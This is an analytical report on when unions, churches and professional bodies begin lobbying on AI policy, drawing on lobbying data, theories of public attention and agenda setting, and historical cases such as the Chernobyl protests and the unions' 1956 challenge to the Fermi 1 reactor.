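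*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, used federal disclosures to count lobbyists who had reported work on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles.

| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Change on previous year | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 24% |
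| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 26% |

AI lobbyists outnumber the organizations they represent mainly because a big organization uses many lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 working on AI in 2025. Some lobbyists also work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of lobbyist and client, and found 6,110 in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. They counted just over 300 clients in 2022, about twice what the OpenSecrets figures imply for that year, probably because they searched for more terms. From 2022 to 2025, AI lobbying grew 168% measured by people, 265% by pairings and more than threefold by clients. The number of clients is the most relevant for forecasting when dormant organizations mobilize, since a company that adds ten lobbyists is not a new participant.

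Figures for 2026 mostly measure money. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter, 36% more than a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for early 2025. Bloomberg Government's earlier *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gave a lower figure, $37.2 million, as the record for any quarter through the end of 2025. The two analyses evidently used different methods, so their totals don't belong in one series. Firms also don't have to divide their income by subject, so a contract covering taxes and AI may be counted in full as AI income.

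The large companies kept raising their lobbying spending during the year. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These figures are not evidence about dormant constituencies, because both companies were already active.

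Oprysko's count of newcomers is more useful. More than 100 clients, including universities, nonprofits and advocacy groups, hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026. One lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, told her that companies had been lobbying on AI "in the abstract" a year earlier and now faced real government action. His explanation matches the demand-side account, but he sells lobbying and so has reason to say that "sitting it out is the expensive option."

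Some of these newcomers had not mobilized in any strong sense. Many wanted to sell AI tools to federal agencies, and others were paying someone to tell them what was happening in Washington. Paying for information is closer in purpose to a level 1 study group than to a level 3 campaign, but the disclosure forms don't distinguish it from paying for a campaign.

### How many are unions, churches or professional bodies

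Of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings in 2025, 1,094 (18%) belonged to clients that Tanglis and O'Grady classed as non-corporate, such as unions, universities and advocacy organizations. If those clients hired as many lobbyists each as companies did, they made up about 180 of the roughly 1,000 clients. If they hired half as many each, there were about 300. Universities and advocacy groups probably account for most of them, so a reasonable estimate for unions, churches and professional bodies is 40 to 100, but it depends on a guess about the share that are universities and advocacy groups. Tanglis and O'Grady may also have classed some professional bodies as corporate, as they seem to have done with the American Hospital Association.

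Even a complete count of registered clients would miss much of the lobbying by churches and the armed forces. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts contacts that churches make on their own behalf, so churches may have been active in Washington even though the 1990s data average 2.9 reports under "religion". It also doesn't require public officials to register, which leaves out the armed forces. Lobbying records can therefore show a union or a medical society moving to level 3, but they will usually miss a denomination that does the same.

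### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which a national law bars states from making their own rules, should be an unusually strong trigger on the demand-side account. An organization with good connections in one state capital can often get what it wants there and ignore Washington. A national bar on state AI rules would threaten those gains and move the decision to Washington, where the organization may have no staff. The Teamsters, for instance, lobbied in California to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and a broad bar could make any such state law unenforceable. Companies have an incentive to support preemption because lobbying one Congress is simpler than lobbying fifty legislatures.

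Federal officials repeatedly threatened to preempt state AI laws. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered adding preemption to the Republican tax and spending law. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) described preemption as a dominant lobbying subject that year. The attempt failed, but in December President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reported that lobbyists who had focused on the White House for more than a year then turned to the lawmakers who would have to enact or block the framework. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues inferred from lobbying reports for 1996 to 2003, that lobbying moves to whichever branch has the initiative.

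The fight then moved into elections. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described super PACs spending to block state AI rules and to punish lawmakers who proposed them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that industries spend this way when they expect major regulatory decisions.

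It is harder to show that preemption brought in organizations that had been silent. Hoefer told Axios in January 2026 that organizations in finance, health care, education and other fields could no longer avoid choosing a side on AI, including those that had never worked on technology policy in Washington (*How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, 2026). Unions, churches and professional bodies took sides too, in some cases only by signing letters, which takes little effort and doesn't appear in lobbying records. But the number of AI lobbyists grew by 469 in 2025, about half the previous year's increase, even though preemption was before Congress for much of 2025. Saturation may explain part of the slowdown, since a quarter of all federal lobbyists already worked on AI. Oprysko named data centers, copyright and AI safety as the issues that brought newcomers to Washington in early 2026.

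Copyright is the clearest case of government attention drawing in a particular organization. The International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers hired a Washington lobbying firm in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Caroline Sutton, told Bloomberg Government that the fast-moving policy debates had convinced her that the association needed a stronger presence in the United States. The recording industry's trade association spent more than $1 million on lobbying that year, about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia. Both groups represent companies whose products AI developers use, so their members largely agree on what they want. The same debate might not draw in an organization whose members are divided. Preemption seems to have raised the stakes for organizations that were already active, but there is less evidence that it mobilized dormant ones.

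### Who answered when Europe asked

A public consultation in the European Union provided a different test of the demand-side account. The European Commission, the EU's executive, invited comments on its plans for AI rules from February to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) studied 505 of the 1,216 submissions, after excluding those from private citizens, respondents outside the EU and respondents who hadn't identified themselves.

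About 40% of these responses came from companies and business associations, and only a quarter of the business respondents worked in technology. The rest came from universities, nongovernmental organizations and a mixed group that included trade unions and public authorities. Many organizations outside the technology industry had a view on AI in 2020, which supports the idea that a government's request can prompt organizations to state their positions before the public cares much.

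The researchers averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about the risks of AI, and to six about how important various mandatory rules were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

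Businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules, as the researchers had predicted, but every group's answers were near the top of the scale. Like a unanimous resolution, this near-agreement doesn't show who would spend money or effort defending human oversight, since almost anyone can call it "very important" on a questionnaire.

Filling in a questionnaire is a level 2 act at most. The study can't show how many respondents went on to hire staff or lobby, and it may overrepresent organizations that already had offices in Brussels. Later consultations on more specific proposals received fewer replies, although a simple reading of the demand-side account implies that interest should have grown as the law came closer. Some organizations may have moved from questionnaires to direct lobbying, and others may have thought their first reply was enough.

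### What parliaments say about AI and work

Whether legislators connect AI with jobs matters especially for unions. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used multilingual word lists to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then had a language model pick out the 5,317 that linked it to work. In a test sample, the model agreed with a human coder about 98% of the time.

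The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the proportion of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these figures imply that speeches on AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches but remained rare, rising from about 0.2% to just under 0.6%.

The researchers also classified the responses that speakers proposed. Promoting and investing in AI made up 55.2% of the mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for affected workers 2.3%. Right-wing parties, including the radical right, mostly described AI as an opportunity, while the radical left mostly described it as a threat and called for limits. Social democrats, the traditional allies of many unions, were divided on the threat but leaned toward promoting AI overall.

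Speeches show what parties are discussing but don't measure what organizations are doing, and the 2026 data cover only four months. The paper suggests that compensation is rare because people who have lost out to AI may not yet have formed stable constituencies. The demand-side account allows the opposite explanation, that such constituencies have little reason to organize for compensation while almost no parliament is discussing it. The speeches fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require data on when unions in the same 33 countries began to lobby. For now, a union deciding where to put its first AI lobbyist would find more legislators already discussing training or limits on employers' use of AI than payments to workers displaced by AI.

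## How rising public attention and sudden events draw organizations in

Legislators choose hearing subjects partly by what worries the public, so public attention can draw an organization into a dispute even when its own members are calm. In the entry rule, attention mainly raises a campaign's expected effect, because officials are more likely to act on a subject that voters have noticed. But attention fades, sometimes before an organization that meets once a year has decided whether to enter.

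### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular five-stage pattern that has little to do with how bad the problem is. Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints much of his essay.

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
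2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also believes that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from large groups. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer issue takes its place.
5. The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs created at the peak carry on.

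This pattern creates a timing problem for organizations. In stage 2, a convention can easily pass a resolution because nobody has yet said who will bear the burden of a solution. In stage 3, that burden becomes clear, and the members who would bear it start to object. An organization that takes a year to decide may be ready to act just as its members begin to disagree and the public begins to lose interest.

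Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These problems usually hurt a minority, often less than 15% of the population. They result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting enough to hold attention for long. Job losses from AI seem to meet the first two conditions, since they are likely to fall on a few occupations at a time while employers and customers gain. Electricity prices are different because everyone pays them. By Downs's reasoning, then, attention is more likely to fade from displaced workers than from the power bills that people blame on data centers.

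### What later tests found

Downs relied on his own observation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by recording 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and mid-1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Peters and Hogwood preferred this measure to spending because a budget can grow unnoticed, while a new agency usually needs a law.

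Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. The 1970s accounted for 67% of all activity on the environment and 54% of activity on energy, while agriculture peaked in the 1930s with only 32%. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas. Government activity peaked a decade later in four areas and earlier only in welfare. Public attention therefore seems to precede or accompany government action, but data grouped by decade can't show whether the lead time is six months or six years.

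They also reported that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the peak than before, as Downs would predict. However, their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, and converting their counts to yearly rates gives a more mixed result.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Events per year before the peak | Events per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
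| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. Their own list left out housing and included education, where total activity was still at its highest in the 1970s. So Downs's claim about what a peak leaves behind is right more often than not. This matters for organizations that miss the peak, because a new agency writes rules and meets with affected groups for decades, which keeps giving those groups reasons to lobby after the public has moved on.

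Public support can last too. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls on the environment, Downs's example. Few people still named pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted. An organization that entered then would have received less press coverage but had about as much public support.

### Why the losing side recruits bystanders

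The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the people in a dispute try to draw others in or keep them out, whereas Downs described attention as something that happens to the public. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight whose result depends on whether the crowd joins in. The winning side wants the crowd to stay out, while the losing side risks little by appealing for help, since it will be beaten anyway if nothing changes.

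In his terms, dormant constituencies are part of the crowd, and someone usually has a motive to recruit them. A forecaster can therefore ask who is losing and which outside body could change the result. Neighbors who lose at a zoning board may ask a church for meeting space and a public endorsement. Companies also look for outside help. AI companies facing unwelcome state rules asked Congress to preempt them, hoping it would be more sympathetic.

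Recruiting has a drawback, because newcomers bring their own demands. A union that joins a campaign for safety testing may want job guarantees in the same bill, and the campaigners can't easily exclude it.

### When image and venue change together

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used Schattschneider's idea to explain why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. For most of that time, the subject is controlled by a policy monopoly, a small group of officials and interest groups that share one policy image and make the decisions. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how such groups keep outsiders away by presenting the subject as technical or dull. They also settle disagreements among themselves, because a public fight would reduce every member's influence. Senior politicians go along because they can only attend to a few issues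 at a time.

The arrangement can collapse quickly because image and venue affect each other. If critics persuade reporters to cover pesticides as a cause of cancer rather than a way to save crops, a health committee that had no reason to deal with farming now has grounds for a hearing. The hearing produces more critical coverage, which gives a court or a state legislature a reason to take up the issue. Each step makes the next more likely, so a small push can have a large effect. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* quotes their 1991 description of the result as a change that allows "interests not generally supportive of the involved industry to intrude". Those interests may include organizations that were dormant until then.

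Baumgartner and Jones's main example is nuclear power. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, describes how they measured attention and tone from indexes of magazine and newspaper articles, venues from records of congressional hearings, and organized interests from a directory of associations. They compared these measures over time for nuclear power and seven other issues, including smoking and pesticides.

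| | In the 1950s | By the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the press | Cheap, clean electricity and scientific progress | Accidents, waste and official secrecy |
| Congress | One Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled the subject | Congress had abolished the joint committee, and many others held hearings |
| Regulation | The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors | Congress had split the commission and created a separate safety regulator |
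| Other venues | Few had a say | Courts, state regulators and voters in some states did |

Press coverage of nuclear power turned from mostly favorable to mostly critical around the end of the 1960s, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, opponents already had several venues for their case and a ready explanation for the accident, which is part of the reason it had such an impact.

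The model has weaknesses. Baumgartner and Jones wrote that two decades after the optimism of 1955 Americans were "just as firmly convinced" that nuclear power was dangerous, but California voters rejected limits on nuclear plants by about two to one in 1976. The press and Congress evidently turned before much of the public did. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry, and the model largely leaves out both. It also explains a collapse afterwards much better than it predicts when one will happen. Cairney notes that a burst of change may not be a single event and can last a long time, which makes its start even harder to identify. A forecaster can still use the model by counting the venues that deal with an issue, because new venues create openings for organizations that the old ones ignored.

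### Sudden events

In that model, an accident is only one possible push. Thomas Birkland studied such pushes in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). By his definition, a focusing event is also uncommon, affects a particular place or community, and may only be a sign of greater harm to come. The public learns of it about as soon as officials do, so officials and companies have no time to prepare their own account.

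Birkland compared natural disasters with oil spills and found that mobilization depended on who was already organized. Oil spills set environmental groups against an industry they already blamed. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within about 17 months, ending years of stalemate. Earthquakes mostly mobilized the seismologists and engineers who already had proposals for safer buildings. Hurricanes caused enormous damage, but the usual response was relief money. Hardly any groups mobilized, since few organizations existed to demand a different hurricane policy and no company was to blame.

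Among AI harms, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals would qualify, while a steady loss of jobs would not, however serious it became.

### The same accident in four countries

The sociologist Edward Walsh made a stronger claim for sudden events. In 1981 he described how protest grew sharply around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and used the term "suddenly imposed grievances" for harms that arrive without warning and give people a reason to act. His account supports Truman's view that disturbances create organizations, although Walsh also recognized that earlier organizing in the area had helped.

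The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 allows a better test because it affected many countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) counted anti-nuclear protests in four countries from 1975 to 1989, using reports from one national newspaper in each. If a sudden harm were enough to mobilize people, all four countries should have reacted in much the same way.

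| Country | Political situation in April 1986 | Protest in the following months |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | A large campaign was under way against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, and the main opposition party supported it | A surge of mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage |
| Switzerland | Construction of a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst was about to start | A few mass demonstrations |
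| France | All major parties supported nuclear power, and the movement had been marginal since 1981 | Slightly more protests, with no significant rise in participation |
| Netherlands | The movement had largely dissolved, and the government quickly postponed its decision on new plants | No change, with a few dozen people at rallies |

Less than a month before the Chernobyl accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated at Wackersdorf, so German organizers already had lists of supporters and a target. Politics also shaped what people thought had happened. Despite federal reassurances, West German state and local governments banned fresh vegetables and closed playgrounds. At Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, lettuces were left in the ground, while French authorities declared very similar lettuces across the river harmless. No major French party contradicted the officials who said there was no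 danger.

Radiation may explain part of the difference. Average first-year doses were higher in West Germany and Switzerland, where protest was also stronger, than in France and the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could judge the doses in the first weeks and that doses varied enormously within countries. Radiation reached up to 400 times the normal level in parts of France, and Germans held mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, in an area that received little radiation. This reply is persuasive about the timing of protest, but four countries are too few to separate the effects of politics and radiation completely.

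They also argued that the success of a nuclear program affects public opinion more than opinion affects the program. By 1988 France had built 103% of the nuclear share it planned in 1974, and the Netherlands 11%. Between 1978 and 1987 French opinion moved slightly toward nuclear power, while the Dutch stayed firmly opposed. On this account, people who can't change something come to accept it. Italy fits this explanation less well, because Italians turned strongly against nuclear power by 1987 and voted against it in a referendum that November, before the government closed its plants.

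The two movements with moderate success had the most participants over the whole period, at about 26,000 per million inhabitants in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, compared with 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. After a partial victory, people have seen that protest works and still have something to protest about. The Dutch and Swiss governments reduced protest by postponing a decision, which took away the target. The pauses on permits for large data centers in Texas and New York may also reduce protest if opponents conclude that they have already won.

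### Who led attention to AI before ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether public attention to AI leads politicians' attention or follows it is now dated. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) covers January 2017 to December 2019, using 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

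One of his models relates each group's attention in a given week to all three groups' attention in the two weeks before. For Congress, it has the form

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁N(t−1) + d₂N(t−2) + error,

where C is posts by Congress, P is posts by the public and N is newspaper articles. If the public leads, past values of P should help predict C even after the model accounts for Congress's own past posts. They did, and they explained about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention. Congress's posts didn't help predict the public's.

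A simpler model compared attention within the same week. An increase of one standard deviation in public posts was associated with 22% more posts by Congress, while the same increase in Congress's posts was associated with only 2% more by the public. The association appeared for AI in general and for its economic side, but was not statistically significant for ethics or competition with China.

The "public" in this study consisted of people who put #AI in their posts in 2018. They were mostly enthusiasts, and only about 5% of their posts touched on ethics, compared with 28% of Congress's. The results therefore suggest that legislators followed an attentive minority with economic interests rather than voters in general. Schiff also cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress. Neither result shows how churches or unions responded, and posting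 takes far less commitment from a legislator than holding a hearing.

### How much AI weighs with voters now

Far more people follow AI today, but polls from autumn 2026 were mixed on how much it affects their votes. Only 35% of adults put AI among their most important issues, yet over half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote. The second figure may be higher because people who think data centers raise their electricity bills also see them as a cost-of-living issue.

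Support for regulation was high well before that. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a December 2025 poll, supporters of more regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 percentage points. An organization that enters the dispute can expect most of its audience to agree with it but to be thinking mainly about prices.

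Sanders and Schneier also argue that some objections to AI have little political weight, such as claims that talking to a customer-service chatbot is an affront to human dignity or that AI-generated media is inauthentic. They think voters respond more to complaints about elites who profit at the public's expense, though they offer no data for this comparison. If they are right, religious bodies have a problem, because they tend to talk about AI in terms of human dignity. A church might attract more attention by opposing a rise in electricity rates than by explaining its view of personhood.

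### Data centers on the ballot

In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier described opposition to data centers as politically mixed and so far local, with active campaigns in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

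These votes are a change of venue in Baumgartner and Jones's sense. A developer who needs a permit usually has to convince a few council members, whereas a ballot measure gives the decision to everyone who votes in the town. In Schattschneider's terms, this brings the crowd into the fight. The issue's image also changed, as opponents talked about utility bills and water and air pollution, which voters can judge without knowing anything about AI models.

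The results don't show that the whole country would vote the same way, since measures reach the ballot mostly where people are already upset. They also haven't changed federal AI policy, so the collapse, if it is one, has so far affected where companies build rather than what they build.

Local ballots make it easier for dormant bodies to take part. A congregation or union local can campaign on one measure without a Washington office or a national vote, and members elsewhere who disagree may never hear of it. Building trades unions could enter on the other side for the same reason. Opponents have blocked or delayed many projects, but others are going ahead, so there are still plenty of targets. Koopmans and Duyvendak found that kind of partial success where protest lasted, so local campaigns seem likely to continue into 2027.

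### Resignations and dismissals at AI companies

In September and October 2026, AI companies produced a different kind of shock. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns.

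The visible responses came from people and groups already working on AI. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Guardrails Action sent its warning letter to politicians in the same month. OpenAI announced in November that four outside organizations would assess its work from inside, but all four specialize in AI. There is no clear case of a church, union or professional association committing staff or money because of these events.

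Birkland's comparison suggests why. The resignations were sudden and everyone heard about them at once, but they were warnings about future harm, and the only people immediately worse off were a few well-paid researchers. Unlike Wackersdorf and Kaiseraugst, they also gave outsiders no particular decision to stop. A dispute over dismissals would normally interest a union, but few AI researchers belong to one.

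Two months is also a short time for a large organization to react. One that meets every summer may not discuss the matter until mid-2027, and federal lobbying reports for October to December 2026 aren't due until January. Attention could still have an effect that no one can see yet, though if Downs is right, attention will probably be weaker by the time of those meetings.

### Whether campaigners should want more attention

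Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its outcome depends on public moods that have little to do with AI. He disputes the assumption, shared by many campaigners, that higher salience helps them because politicians will act once voters care. If job losses become a big story, people will blame AI for unemployment from any cause, and support for a bill will depend more on the inflation rate than on the bill's merits. Politicians will also fit AI to causes they already have. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, came to support a pause on AI as part of a long campaign against corporate power.

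Leicht therefore advises both industry and its critics to keep precise policies, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, away from public attention as long as possible. For issues that will become prominent anyway, he recommends preparing proposals that politicians can use when that happens. He acknowledges the democratic objection to keeping voters out of a decision, but argues that elected officials should have a chance to produce something for voters to judge.

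The opposing view is that nothing passes without public pressure, because companies will outspend their critics in any quiet negotiation. Sanders and Schneier want candidates to campaign openly against the harms of AI. They point out that Congress rejected preemption almost unanimously, but this quiet support among legislators did not stop President Trump from issuing an executive order that threatened states that regulate AI with lawsuits and a loss of funds.

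Leicht agrees that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to displaced workers, could never pass quietly. He also warns companies that refusing every compromise will push moderate critics to stir up public anger. The disagreement is thus mostly about whether companies would accept meaningful safety rules without the threat of public anger.

The older evidence partly supports both sides. In the records that Peters and Hogwood studied, government activity seldom peaked before public concern did, which supports the view that pressure is necessary. They also observed that governments make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time. In the 1940s, 76% of the changes to federal commerce organizations were replacements, many of them for bodies created in the rush of the New Deal. This supports Leicht's concern about imprecise laws, but it also suggests that officials can repair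 some of them later. His case is strongest where a bad rule would be hard to reverse or would do its damage before anyone could fix it.

The preemption dispute also bears on which organizations will enter. Leicht observes that people unite easily against something when an issue is prominent. Musicians in Nashville and people who fear human extinction both opposed the bar on state rules, but they began to disagree once the question became which rules to adopt. A professional association with divided members can likewise oppose a bad bill more easily than it can choose a good one. Preemption should be easy for such associations to oppose, because members who want different state laws can all object to losing the option. So far, though, it has mostly drawn in organizations that were already active.

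## Nuclear power: which organizations entered, and when

Public attention does not fully explain when organizations entered the dispute over nuclear power in the United States. Protest peaked around the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, but three labor unions took legal action over a reactor near Detroit in 1956, when most Americans supported nuclear power or ignored it and no public-interest group opposed it. A federation of churches and a group of doctors acted in the spring of 1979, but both had started preparing before the accident.

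### The unions against Fermi 1

In January 1956, a consortium led by the president of the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 from Toledo, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor, which makes plutonium fuel while it generates power. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

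The federal Atomic Energy Commission had to decide on the application. Its outside safety advisers had doubts about Fermi 1, partly because a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955. On June 6, 1956, they wrote that there was too little information to be sure Fermi 1 could run at that site without danger to the public.

Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe how this internal letter led to a legal challenge in less than three months. On June 29, Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with the chairman, Lewis Strauss, read the letter's conclusions to a House subcommittee. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about them. Anderson chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy and had a long-running feud with Strauss. The Commission issued a provisional construction permit on August 4 over Murray's objection.

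That day, Anderson and Congressman Chet Holifield met Leo Goodman, who handled atomic energy for the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. They ruled out a picket line, which would have broken federal labor law. They also hoped the governor of Michigan would sue, but he later decided the permit's conditions were adequate. The unions' better option was to request a hearing, which the Commission's rules allowed them to do within thirty days. Anderson urged Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, to request one. On August 31, the auto, electrical and paper workers' unions filed identical petitions.

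### Why the unions acted so early

The three unions had many members in the Detroit and Toledo area. They claimed that the reactor would endanger those members' health, safety and property, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. They relied on section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Few opponents of a new technology have had such a direct legal route, though this one had a deadline.

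Acting also required few resources. The electrical workers' own general counsel, Benjamin Sigal, led the case. A physicist from a lobbying group for publicly owned utilities listed the technical issues to raise, a former Commission lawyer joined the planning, and the joint committee's staff offered informal help. There was little risk of division because auto and paper workers did not build reactors. Reuther said he supported nuclear power and would welcome Fermi 1 if the facts showed it was safe.

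Historians disagree about the unions' motives. Labor wanted the government, not private utilities, to lead the development of nuclear power, and in late July the House had voted 203 to 191 to shelve a bill for government-built reactors. It was also an election year. Donald Montgomery, a union staff member, told Reuther that the time was "ripe to expose" the permit as proof that Strauss would relax safety rules to show that private enterprise could build reactors. Southern (2014), in *Changing Nature*, calls the case the first known grassroots protest against nuclear power and disputes the view that the unions used safety to hide their aim of public ownership.

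Montgomery's memo supports both readings, because he cited the safety advisers' letter as evidence that only the government could manage the technology. But labor had opposed giving private utilities a larger role since at least 1954, so that preference can't explain why the unions acted in August 1956. The leaked letter, the lost House vote and a permit that set a thirty-day deadline were all new that summer.

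The unions also had some experience with the subject. The AFL-CIO was already at level 3 on who should own nuclear plants, with a staff subcommittee on atomic energy and officials who often testified in Congress. The three unions went from near silence on reactor safety to level 4 less than a month after the permit, because they already employed people who knew the subject and the politicians. A forecaster would have been right to call them dormant on reactor safety in June 1956, but would have been very surprised by how far they had mobilized by September.

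### What the case achieved

The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and filled 3,919 pages of transcript. Reporters crowded the first session but soon lost interest. The Commission told its employees not to testify voluntarily except on its behalf and warned its consultants that doing so could break conflict-of-interest laws. It later narrowed the warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions.

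During the hearing, the Commission also signed a contract to give the project up to $4.45 million in research, services and training. Reuther and Sigal complained to the joint committee, which refused the first $1.5 million and approved the same sum for general breeder research instead. The unions thus won in Congress while they were still contesting the case before the Commission.

The Commission upheld the company's permit in 1958 and again in 1959. In June 1960, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal because the Commission had to establish, before construction began, that the reactor could operate safely. A year later, the Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two, holding that a definitive safety finding could wait until the company applied for an operating license. Construction had continued during almost all of the dispute. Justice William O. Douglas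 warned in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, momentum would favor the company over the public.

The unions got some of what they wanted. The Commission released the advisers' letter, and in 1957 Congress required a more open licensing process. But their appeals court victory, which looked like the high point of the campaign, lasted only a year.

In January 1961, during the case, an explosion at SL-1, a small military reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators, and two unions used the accident to support causes they already had. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts that Reuther used it against Fermi 1, which was 300 times larger, while critics replied that most of the radioactivity had stayed inside the SL-1 building. A local of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers cited the accident in asking for an investigation of emergency planning and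 pay for members who had lost work through overexposure.

### Why labor later backed nuclear plants

On October 8, 1971, the president of the Michigan State AFL-CIO, William Marshall, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to endorse a proposed nuclear plant at Midland, Michigan. He said his board had satisfied itself that the plant was safe and would provide adequate energy for future generations. He also asked a Michigan congressman, Charles Chamberlain (1971), to help "publicly or privately" to get the plant approved, and Chamberlain forwarded the endorsement. Asking a politician to press an agency is lobbying, so the federation was at level 3, in favor of construction.

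This was less of a reversal of the unions' 1956 position than it appears. The unions that fought Fermi 1 had opposed that reactor, not nuclear power in general. Midland was a water-cooled plant, a type that engineers knew much better than Fermi 1's sodium-cooled breeder. Different organizations were also speaking for labor. The auto workers had left the AFL-CIO in 1968, while a state federation represents many trades, including those that build power stations. Marshall's letter did not mention construction jobs, but they were the obvious gain for those unions.

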